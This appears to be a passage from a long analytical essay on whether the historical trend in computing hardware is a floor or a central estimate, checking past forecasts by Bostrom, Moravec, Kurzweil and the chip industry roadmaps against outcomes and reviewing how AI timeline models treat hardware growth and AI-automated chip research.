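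This distinction matters for hardware because halving the price of computing doubles the number of automated researchers but does not by itself enable them to invent a better transistor if they could not before. Forethought's second adjustment, from 3 to 6, depends on better chips leading to better models, not just more copies. Otherwise, the industry could have a huge number of automated engineers and still have to wait for a few people or experiments to settle questions the machines could not.

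### Ord's theorem and the speed of the loop

Even where r is well above 1, better chips can help design their successors only after someone has made them. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of such a loop takes. The differential equations used so far leave it out, because in them every improvement starts helping researchers immediately.

Ord replaced the continuous curve with separate steps. Let Aₙ be the level of technology after n times round the loop, and let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth. Technology becomes infinite at a finite date only under two conditions:

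T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite time

Aₙ grows without bound as n increases.

Each step adds a finite amount, so no finite number of steps can reach infinity. Infinitely many steps fit into a finite period only if their durations have a finite sum. If the sum is finite and technology eventually passes every level, it passes them all before the period ends.

Yudkowsky's generation times of two years, one year, six months and so on meet the time condition because they add up to four years. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. About 12,000 generations would fit into the first ten years, and the number completed by any later date would still be finite.

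If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, performance cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains become. Growth could still be super-exponential. For example, if a loop always takes two years and improves chips 2-fold the first time, 4-fold the second and 16-fold the third, the doubling time shrinks from 24 months to 12 and then to 6. After six years, chips are 128 times better, compared with eight times on the old trend. If each round instead multiplied performance by the same factor, growth would settle into an exponential, possibly a much faster one than before.

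Ord's result therefore removes the prediction of infinite growth but leaves the case for treating the past trend as a lower bound. The length of the feedback loop matters to a forecaster mainly because it delays the point at which chips begin to improve faster than the trend.

### How long the old trend could continue

Feedback loops that run through chips are slower than those that run through software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it takes months to bring a new technology into existing factories, many more months to produce a stock of the new chips, and years to build a new factory. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades. Some of these delays would shrink if AI sped up engineering in general, but each probably has a minimum length.

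Suppose AI takes over all chip research today on a fixed budget, starting at the present level of effort, with λ = 1 and r = 4. Results take three years to reach the chips on sale, so all improvements in the chips sold during those years come from research that is already finished.

| Years after AI takes over the research | Old trend | With automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
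| 4 | 4-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 5 | 5.7-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 6 | 8-fold | 13-fold |
| 9 | 23-fold | about 240-fold |

For three years the trend holds exactly, although the research behind it has changed completely. After six years the excess over the trend is about 60%, still less than one standard deviation of the forecast error for a technology as volatile as transistors. By the ninth year the acceleration is unmistakable, if physical limits allow it to continue that long.

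The delay differs between the quantities that people call Moore's law. Price-performance could respond soonest, because a new design for an existing manufacturing process needs no changes to the factory. Transistor density can't improve until a new process is ready. Better designs would raise installed capacity early, but the number of chips could not rise much faster until new factories opened.

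If the delay is five years instead of three, the same calculation gives about a 120-fold gain after ten years, compared with 32-fold on the old trend. If the delay is ten years, automated research would not change the chips on sale within that decade.

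## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Many dates that forecasters of the 1990s gave for future hardware have now passed, so their extended trends can be compared with what engineers built. Forecasts of how automated research will affect chips cannot yet be scored. A single outcome cannot show which percentile a trend line represented, since even a well-judged 10th-percentile lower bound fails one time in ten. Calling a line a floor or a ceiling in hindsight therefore means only that the outcome landed clearly above or below it, respectively.

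### Bostrom's sixteen doublings

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when supercomputers would match the raw computing power of a human brain. He multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the firing rate and the bits per signal, and got an upper bound of about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest machine in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². Bostrom took Moore's law to mean that speed doubles every 18 months, but noted that recent data suggested 12 months. He therefore expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ by about 2024 at the slower rate and 2015 at the faster one.

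The gap is a factor of about 67,000, or 16 doublings. Those doublings would take until late 2021 at the slower rate and late 2013 at the faster one, so Bostrom's dates include a margin of a year or two.

The outcome is on record in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. The leader in November 1997 was a machine at Sandia National Laboratories with a speed of 1.338 × 10¹², according to TOP500's *ASCI Red*. The first leader above 10¹⁷ was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which reached 1.223 × 10¹⁷ in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). The gain over those 247 months was about 91,400-fold, or 16.5 doublings:

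247 / 16.5 ≈ 15 months per doubling.

That is halfway between Bostrom's two rates. The theoretical peak speed of China's Sunway TaihuLight had already passed 10¹⁷ in June 2016, which gives a doubling time of 14 months.

The average hides a steady slowdown. The table compares the record at three later dates with both of Bostrom's rates, extended from ASCI Red.

| Date | Record speed | Doubling time since previous row | 12-month line | 18-month line |
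|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 12.5 months | 1.2 times too high | 5 times too low |
| June 2018 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 17 months | 17 times too high | 7 times too low |
| November 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 24 months | 330 times too high | 2.5 times too low |

The 12-month line was an excellent central estimate for eight years and later became an upper bound. The 18-month line has been a lower bound throughout, but the margin above it is shrinking. If we assume the volatility of transistor costs, independent shocks and twenty years of data behind each line, the 2018 outcome falls at about the 3rd percentile of a forecast centred on the 12-month line and the 89th percentile of one centred on the 18-month line.

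Bostrom had limited his own claim, writing that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond fifteen years, or about 2012. He was right to do so. TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) puts growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines "well below" the long-term trend that lasted until 2013.

The latest figure may exaggerate the slowdown. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) links this to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. A ranking of scientific supercomputers is therefore now a poorer guide to the largest machines anyone can build.

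### How much of the gain was money

ASCI Red cost $55 million, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*, and WikiChip puts Summit at about $200 million. The Summit estimate is plausible because Physics Today's *DOE takes another step toward exascale computing* (2015) reports a single $325 million contract for Summit and a somewhat smaller sister machine. The budget rose about 3.6-fold, which accounts for 1.9 of the 16.5 doublings in speed, or 11% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Consumer prices rose by more than half over the same period, so the share is nearer 7% after adjusting for inflation. If the budget had stayed at ASCI Red's level, speed would have doubled every 16 to 17 months and passed 10¹⁷ in about 2019 or 2020, which is still within Bostrom's range.

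Most of the gain came from better chips. ASCI Red had 9,152 processors, and Summit had about 34,800 processors and graphics chips. Both machines cost about $6,000 per chip, but Summit's chips were on average 24,000 times as fast. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) found in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that ordinary processors improved by 45% a year, which would have given only about a 2,100-fold gain over the whole period. Graphics chips probably supplied most of the remaining factor of eleven. Bostrom had expected large numbers of moderately fast processors working in parallel, but he did not mention graphics chips.

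Across the whole list, machine size mattered more. Strohmaier and colleagues found that speed grew by 91% a year until 2008, while the number of processors per machine grew by 29% a year, which accounts for about 40% of the growth in speed on a logarithmic scale. After 2008 the speed of the slowest machine on the list grew by only 55% a year. Individual processors kept improving as fast as before, but buyers almost stopped adding more of them to each machine. Extending the earlier trend for eleven years would have given a 1,000-fold gain, whereas the new rate gives about 100-fold.

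Higher spending has contributed more to the speed of record machines since Summit. Oak Ridge Today's *NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) covers the order for the machine later called El Capitan, which TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists at 1.809 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second. El Capitan is about 15 times as fast as Summit for three times the price, so a budget held at Summit's level would have bought only a fivefold gain in this class of machine. On a logarithmic scale, the larger budget accounts for about 40% of the growth in speed, and speed per dollar doubled only about every three years. The comparison is rough because the two contracts may cover different things.

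### Clock speeds and sizes in the industry's roadmaps

The chip industry has also made its own forecasts. Engineers from competing companies agreed on targets up to fifteen years ahead and published them in *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) and its other editions. Design & Reuse reported the clock speeds from the 1999 edition, and Andrew Kahng (2002), an engineer who worked on the roadmap, reproduced those from the 2001 edition.

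| Year | 1999 roadmap | 2001 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.9 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| 2005 | 4.15 GHz | 5.2 GHz |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 GHz |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 GHz |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 GHz |

The roadmap's 1999 target for 2005 was slightly too high, but the engineers raised it in 2001, only three years before Intel cancelled its 4 GHz processor. The 2001 target for 2007 is higher than the roughly 6 GHz that the fastest processors reach today. The target for 2016 was at least five times too high, so the roadmap's projection turned out to be an upper bound.

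The 2001 roadmap forecast slower growth in clock speed than the earlier trend. The length of a clock cycle is the time a signal takes to pass through one logic gate multiplied by the number of gates it passes through. Before 2001, designers had reduced both. Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, explains that the number of gates was nearing a practical minimum, equivalent to about 12 standard gate delays per cycle. The roadmap therefore projected that clock speed would rise only as fast as transistor speed, by about 17% a year in the long run. Like Moore's 1975 revision, the forecast excluded a source of growth that was running out. It failed because transistors could not keep getting faster at that rate without using too much power.

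The roadmap's engineers cut its target for clock speed growth to 8% a year in 2007, to keep each chip within 130 watts, and later to 4% because of leakage. They could see by 2007 that actual clock speeds were flattening, but Kahng recalls that they felt a target of no growth would "stall device and circuit innovation" that other products needed. A roadmap target is therefore partly a request to suppliers, and forecasters misread it if they treat it as a median estimate.

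For component size, the industry instead underestimated progress. In 1994 it planned to shrink the smallest features to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but companies did so every two. They went from 350 nanometres in 1995 to 130 nanometres in 2001, three years ahead of schedule. According to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), companies that want to lead the industry treat the targets as something to beat, which is a reason to expect faster progress than planned.

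The 2001 edition returned to the three-year cycle. It projected that a mid-range processor would go from 69 million transistors per square centimetre in 2001 to 2.2 billion in 2016, a 32-fold rise. After the turn of the century, density actually doubled about every two and a half years, a rise of about 64-fold in fifteen years. The edition's density projection was therefore about half the actual figure, while its clock speed projection was at least five times too high.

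Companies reached that density even though some parts did not shrink on schedule. Under the 2001 targets, the transistor's gate, which switches the current, was to shrink from 65 nanometres to 9 by 2016. Allan's (2010) draft slides for a later edition show no reduction in gate length for 2008 and 2009, with other process changes meant to keep speed and power on target.

Whether one later target was met depends on which operations are counted. Kahng (2010), in *The Technology Roadmap*, cites a goal from the roadmap's 2007 edition of 220 trillion operations per second on a single consumer chip by 2022. Nvidia's H100, released that year, exceeds this more than fourfold on 16-bit numbers but falls well short on 32-bit numbers. It also costs $30,000, so it is not really a consumer chip.

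### Computing per thousand dollars

Moravec and Kurzweil focused more on what an ordinary buyer could afford. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec estimated that a computer needs 1,000 million instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

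Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* provides a starting point with a $1,600 Apple laptop, sold in 1999, that ran at 500 million instructions per second, or about 3 × 10⁸ per $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 3090 is a reasonable choice for measuring the outcome. This graphics card went on sale in 2020 for about $1,500 and performs 35 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

| Computing per $1,000 in 2020 | Operations per second |
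|---|---|
| Laptop of 1999, doubling every 12 months | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Laptop of 1999, doubling every 18 months | 5 × 10¹² |
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Graphics card of 2020 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |

The actual doubling time was just under 16 months, close to the figure for supercomputers. Moravec believed that computing per dollar was doubling every year by 1998, and extending that rate gives about 28 times the card's actual computing per dollar. But his predicted decade required doubling only every 14 to 20 months. At the card's price, 10¹⁴ operations per second cost about $4,300 in 2020, so his date looks like a sound central estimate.

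The extrapolation looks worse if an "instruction" means a step in an ordinary program. A 16-core desktop processor runs a few hundred billion such instructions per second, which is hundreds of times fewer than 10¹⁴. The graphics card's price also excludes the computer it needs, whereas the laptop's price included everything.

Kurzweil's 2001 curve proved to be an upper bound at twenty years, overestimating the graphics card's performance per dollar by a factor of about 50, or 30 after adjusting for inflation. The prediction would succeed if each ordinary calculation counted as 100 neural network calculations, the exchange rate he used. But a graphics card is already the kind of specialised hardware that this rate was meant to anticipate, so applying the full factor would count much of the same gain twice.

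Kurzweil's 2005 book also repeated the roadmap's error on clock speed. According to the source note *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the chart's figures for 2001 to 2016 all came from the roadmap's 2002 update, so even the points for years already past were projections. Clock speeds had stalled by the time the book appeared.

Uncertainty about how much computing power would match the human brain was as large as uncertainty about the hardware trend. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate in the 1970s was 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of his later figure. Bostrom's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ spans ten doublings, which would take more than twelve years at the pace of 1997 to 2018. A forecast can therefore be right about when hardware will reach a given speed but wrong about what it will be able to do at that speed.

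### A four-year check

In late 2021 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that computing hardware still had plenty of room to improve. He reviewed his argument in *The pace of progress, 4 years later* and found that transistor density was below trend. The densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, while a doubling every two and a half years would have made them four times as dense. He noted that the M1 had been above trend, that chips from the next manufacturing generation were about to appear, and that density had often lagged this far before a major release.

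He had predicted that the performance of AI accelerators would follow transistor density, but it rose so much faster that he could no longer see density's contribution. Designers had filled the chips with grids of multipliers suited to neural networks. A forecast of AI computing based on density would have been a lower bound, even though density itself fell short of expectations.

The successor to the ITRS roadmap moved its target of an 8-nanometre half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring wires, from 2028 to 2033. Extending the 2001 schedule would have put it in about 2025. The roadmap attributes the recent delay partly to other ways of saving space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. The writer could not tell whether engineers had hit a barrier or had kept finding easier gains elsewhere.

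Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the 2021 essay, gave ordinary AI chips a 65% chance of about a 10-fold gain in energy efficiency (operations per joule) by 2028 and a 10% chance of about a 100-fold gain. Doubling every two years over that period would give an 8- to 11-fold gain, so the trend falls slightly below the middle of his forecast. He later guessed that smaller transistors would contribute only a factor of two and better arithmetic units a factor of five.

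The writer had been more pessimistic. His provisional estimate, from the AI model Claude, was a gain of about 2.9-fold so far on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. At that pace the gain would reach roughly 8-fold by 2028, just short of Cannell's tenfold mark. The estimate excludes the move to still shorter numbers, which could push the gain past tenfold for buyers who can use them.

### Patterns in the record

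| Quantity | Extended trend | Horizon | Outcome | The line proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 1994 roadmap | 7 years | 3 years early | a floor |
| Transistor density | 2001 roadmap | 15 years | about 2 times higher | a floor |
| Clock speed | 1999 roadmap | 6 years | slightly lower | near the middle |
| Clock speed | 2001 roadmap | 15 years | at least 5 times lower | a ceiling |
| Record supercomputer | 18-month doubling | 20.6 years | 7 times higher | a floor |
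| Record supercomputer | 12-month doubling | 20.6 years | 17 times lower | a ceiling |
| Computing per $1,000 | Moravec's date | 22 to 32 years | roughly on time | near the middle |
| Computing per $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | about 20 years | 30 to 50 times lower | a ceiling |

Growth in clock speed depended on a single physical method, and after that method stopped working, forecasts of clock speed became less accurate every year. Forecasts of total speed and computing per dollar held up better because engineers could replace a failing source of growth with another, first more processors and then graphics chips. The forecasts that overshot the most extended the fastest recent growth rate for two decades. Extending the same rate for less than ten years predicted supercomputer speed well.

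These forecasts are not a random sample. People remember Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil for their writing about AI, and thinkers who expect machines to match the brain soon have a reason to notice fast trends. Their forecasts also survive because they contain numbers and dates that people can check, which vaguer forecasts lack. Farmer and Lafond's systematic hindcasts avoid much of this selection problem.

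The eight rows are also not independent tests. Most of the forecasts date from around 1998, when computing was improving unusually fast, and the end of voltage scaling a few years later contributed to the worst overshoots. A similar set of forecasts from 1975, when Moore expected progress to slow, or from 2012, just before demand for AI chips took off, could easily have contained more that proved to be lower bounds.

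## How forecasting models use the trend

Bostrom and Moravec predicted a date by extending a single trend line. Since 2020, AI forecasters have usually modeled hardware growth together with spending and software. Whether the hardware trend in such a model is a lower bound or a central estimate depends on what the forecaster allows to change it and on the forecast's conditions.

### A fixed rate with a cap

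The best-known of these models comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra treated computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. She estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's, then worked out when someone could afford them. Her median date was 2050.

The spread in her forecast comes mostly from the training requirement. She considered six hypotheses for it, ranging from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution. In her main settings, hardware follows a single path. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, doubling every two and a half years up to a limit of 10²⁴.

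The cap allows a 2.5-million-fold gain, or 21 doublings, which would take until about 2078. Conventional chips would probably reach their energy-efficiency limit first. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, so even with free chips, 10²⁴ operations per dollar would require about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. That is nearly 100 times Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's middle estimate of the limit for 16-bit operations. On their estimate, the cost of electricity alone would stop the trend in the early 2060s. The cap therefore hardly affects a forecast with a median of 2050.

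Later data lie above Cotra's path. Her path doubles every two and a half years, or grows 32% a year, which is below even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for recent AI chips. Her starting level was also too low. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for five years performs about 6 × 10²² operations on 16-bit numbers. It costs roughly $52,000, including its share of servers, networking, buildings and electricity, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. That is three times Cotra's figure for 2025, or about four years ahead of her schedule.

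Spending departed further from Cotra's assumptions. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the hardware cost of the leading machines has nearly doubled every year, reaching about $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025. A training run uses a machine for only part of its life, so the dollar amounts are not comparable, but the growth rates are. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although most of Cotra's assumptions held up better than her critics' alternatives.

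One of those critics thought she should have expected slower growth. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that anyone who extends Moore's law for decades must explain why Rock's law, the rising cost of factories, would not continue too. If factory spending stayed at a stable share of the economy, its growth would slow about sixfold. If that spending had driven a 3.5-year doubling time in operations per dollar, the doubling time would then lengthen to about twenty years. So far, factory costs have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts while price-performance has improved faster than Cotra's rate, so the two trends are not linked closely enough for the objection to hold.

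A single doubling time also doesn't specify which percentile it represents. A 2022 forecasting tournament avoided this problem by having participants forecast the price of a fixed amount of computing speed at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. These medians are central estimates, and they allow the pace of price change to vary between dates.

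### Chip progress that responds to research

Tom Davidson published a model in 2023 with no fixed hardware trend. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a feedback loop. A better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware research. This makes computing cheaper, which makes it possible to train a still better AI.

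While humans do all the chip research, progress in the model depends on how fast research effort grows, with diminishing returns. AI then takes over research tasks one by one, and people move to the tasks that remain. In a simplified version, suppose that every task is indispensable and that AI does its share at negligible cost. If AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, so research effort doubles. If progress is proportional to effort, a two-year hardware doubling time at first drops to one year. Automating 20% of the tasks would at first shorten it only to 19 months, while automating 90% would shorten it to about ten weeks. These times would then lengthen again as research became harder.

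Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the main result as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5. If the past trend continues, hardware improves only 2.7-fold in 2.9 years. By default, the model assumes a one-year delay before new chips come into use, about a third of that time, and new factories take longer. Faster chip research therefore has little time to have an effect in the median case, but plenty in the slow ones.

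With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that general AI, which can do almost any cognitive task, would arrive in 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that computing and algorithms then both improved faster than he had expected. With the newer data, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. His original computing path was therefore too low, even though the model included the feedback. Computing grew past that path before AI was doing much chip research, so rapid growth in spending is a more likely explanation than the feedback.

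*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, connects hardware research to a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to invest and how to divide their computing power between training AI and running it. Computing growth in the model depends on assumptions about investment, economic frictions and the returns to research. With the model's median parameters, general AI arrives in 2034.

### Forecasts for a world without general AI

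Other forecasters leave the feedback out on purpose. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, considers what happens if AI has not brought a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Rising budgets had let the computing power behind the largest training runs grow about 3.55-fold a year. Once budgets stop rising, it can grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold gain expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 or 23 years.

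One commenter on this forecast derived the 1.4 from its components, conditional on no general AI arriving by 2045. Performance per unit of chip area had been growing about 1.35-fold a year, with density contributing 1.25 and Nvidia's designs 1.1. The commenter expected density growth to slow to between 1.1 and 1.2, possibly with some jumps from new kinds of chip, and settled on 1.25 for performance per area, which is a doubling about every three years. Cheaper manufacturing and a one-time fourfold gain from shrinking profit margins at Nvidia would together add a factor of about 1.1 a year, bringing annual growth in price-performance to roughly 1.4-fold.

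The fourfold gain is too high. According to another participant, Nvidia's products make up about $22 billion of the $50 billion cost of building a gigawatt of data centre. If those products cost a quarter as much, the total would fall to $33.5 billion, a gain of only 1.5-fold. With this smaller gain spread over twenty years and the commenter's other figures unchanged, price-performance growth falls to about 1.34-fold a year.

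A further objection was that chip research depends on chip sales, so if spending on chips levelled off, research budgets would too, and efficiency gains might drop to near zero. This overstates the slowdown if the returns to research are close to 5, because progress would then slow gradually instead of stopping. The reply was that the trend was only "an anchor", something concrete to adjust, and that using it did not require confidence that it would last.

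A forecast that assumes no general AI by 2045 can be a sound central estimate under that condition and still be low overall. The condition excludes futures in which AI labour speeds up chip research. Among the remaining futures, it favours those with slower hardware growth, because fast growth makes general AI more likely to arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that no general AI arrives by 2045, and expects growth to exceed the conditional median whenever it does arrive. Growth then falls below that median in half of the 40%, so the conditional median is the 20th percentile of the full forecast.

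The full forecast would also need to include futures in which general AI arrives but governments restrict chip production or a war stops it. Including them would move the conditional median back towards the middle.

### Slower growth in computing, faster progress in AI

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, uses a condition that makes its dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would give. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stated that their dates are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes futures in which companies or governments deliberately slow down.

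The group's assumptions about computing are more cautious than that condition might suggest. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. It also projected that the leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world total has actually grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That pace cannot last if quarterly sales grow only 2.5-fold a year, as You found, because a total's growth rate eventually falls to that of the additions to it.

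The project's newer work forecasts a sharper slowdown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on it, projects that yearly growth in AI capacity will fall from 3.4-fold historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest features on chips. Capacity would reach about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. These figures measure power, not computing. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, 1.25-fold growth in power would mean 1.75-fold growth in computing.

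| Forecast | Quantity | Assumed growth per year | Comparable recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after 2025 | price-performance | 1.32-fold | 1.49-fold |
| Cotra, after 2025 | spending on the largest training run | 1.41-fold | 1.9-fold |
| LessWrong comment, to 2045 | performance per chip area | 1.25-fold | 1.35-fold |
| AI 2027, to 2027 | total AI computing power | 2.25-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Europe 2031, in 2031 | AI capacity in gigawatts | 1.25-fold | 2.2-fold |

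Every assumed rate in the table is below the recent one, so these forecasters have already allowed for a slowdown. They have good reason to, because the recent rate includes an investment boom that cannot continue for long. But growth could exceed their figures if the slowdown comes late, even without any help from AI researchers.

The effect of slower computing growth on AI depends on the model's other assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. In its model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing growth fell from 3.4-fold to 1.84-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

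In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by contrast, software supplies most of the progress towards general AI in most simulations. Lowering the projected growth of computing and staff delayed a superhuman programmer by only about a year. The model leaves out the automation of chip research and production, so its projected computing growth does not change when AI takes over software research. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of AI that can do all of a company's coding. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised this to 60% by hand, partly because AI might by then be speeding up hardware and the wider economy.

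Events in 2026 tested the software side. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had raised the pace 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at less than 4%.

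That speed-up is in AI research and does not show that chips are improving faster. But Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. If they are even roughly right, a hardware forecast that assumes no general AI before 2045 describes an unlikely scenario.

### What "conservative" means

Suppose there is a 70% chance that computing keeps doubling every two years for a decade, and a 30% chance that AI labour soon cuts the doubling time to one year. The two outcomes are 32-fold and 1,024-fold. The median stays at 32-fold, since that outcome has more than half the probability, while the mean is

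0.7 × 32 + 0.3 × 1,024 ≈ 330.

Each percentage point of probability added to the faster case raises the mean by about 10. The median stays the same until the faster case passes 50%, then jumps to 1,024-fold. Two forecasters who give the faster case similar probabilities, such as 45% and 55%, can therefore report medians that differ by a factor of 32.

In this example, 32-fold is both the lowest possible outcome and the median. Adding ordinary uncertainty separates the two. If each case has the ten-year spread of transistor costs, with independent shocks, the median rises to about 54-fold. The 10th percentile is about 12-fold, 32-fold is the 35th percentile, and the 90th percentile is about 1,500-fold.

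Which of these numbers is conservative depends on the decision. A laboratory whose research plan works only if computing becomes much cheaper should budget for roughly the 12-fold gain. A regulator who must have rules in place before cheap computing makes some danger widespread should prepare for the 1,500-fold gain, because assuming a slower trend risks finishing the rules too late.

Encryption is a simple case. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible key. To keep the same margin of safety for twenty years, someone who expects computing to double every two and a half years would add 8 bits, while someone who allows for a doubling every year would add 20. Using the longer key adds little work, while a key that is too short could expose everything it protects.

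Cautious assumptions also compound when a model has several inputs. Suppose a forecaster wants a cautious path for total computing power and sets three independent, equally uncertain growth rates (price-performance, spending and the share of spending that goes to AI) at their 10th percentiles. The combined path is then at about the 1st percentile instead of the 10th, because all three rates are unlikely to be that low at once. To get the 10th percentile, the forecaster has to combine the full distributions first and then take the 10th percentile of the result.
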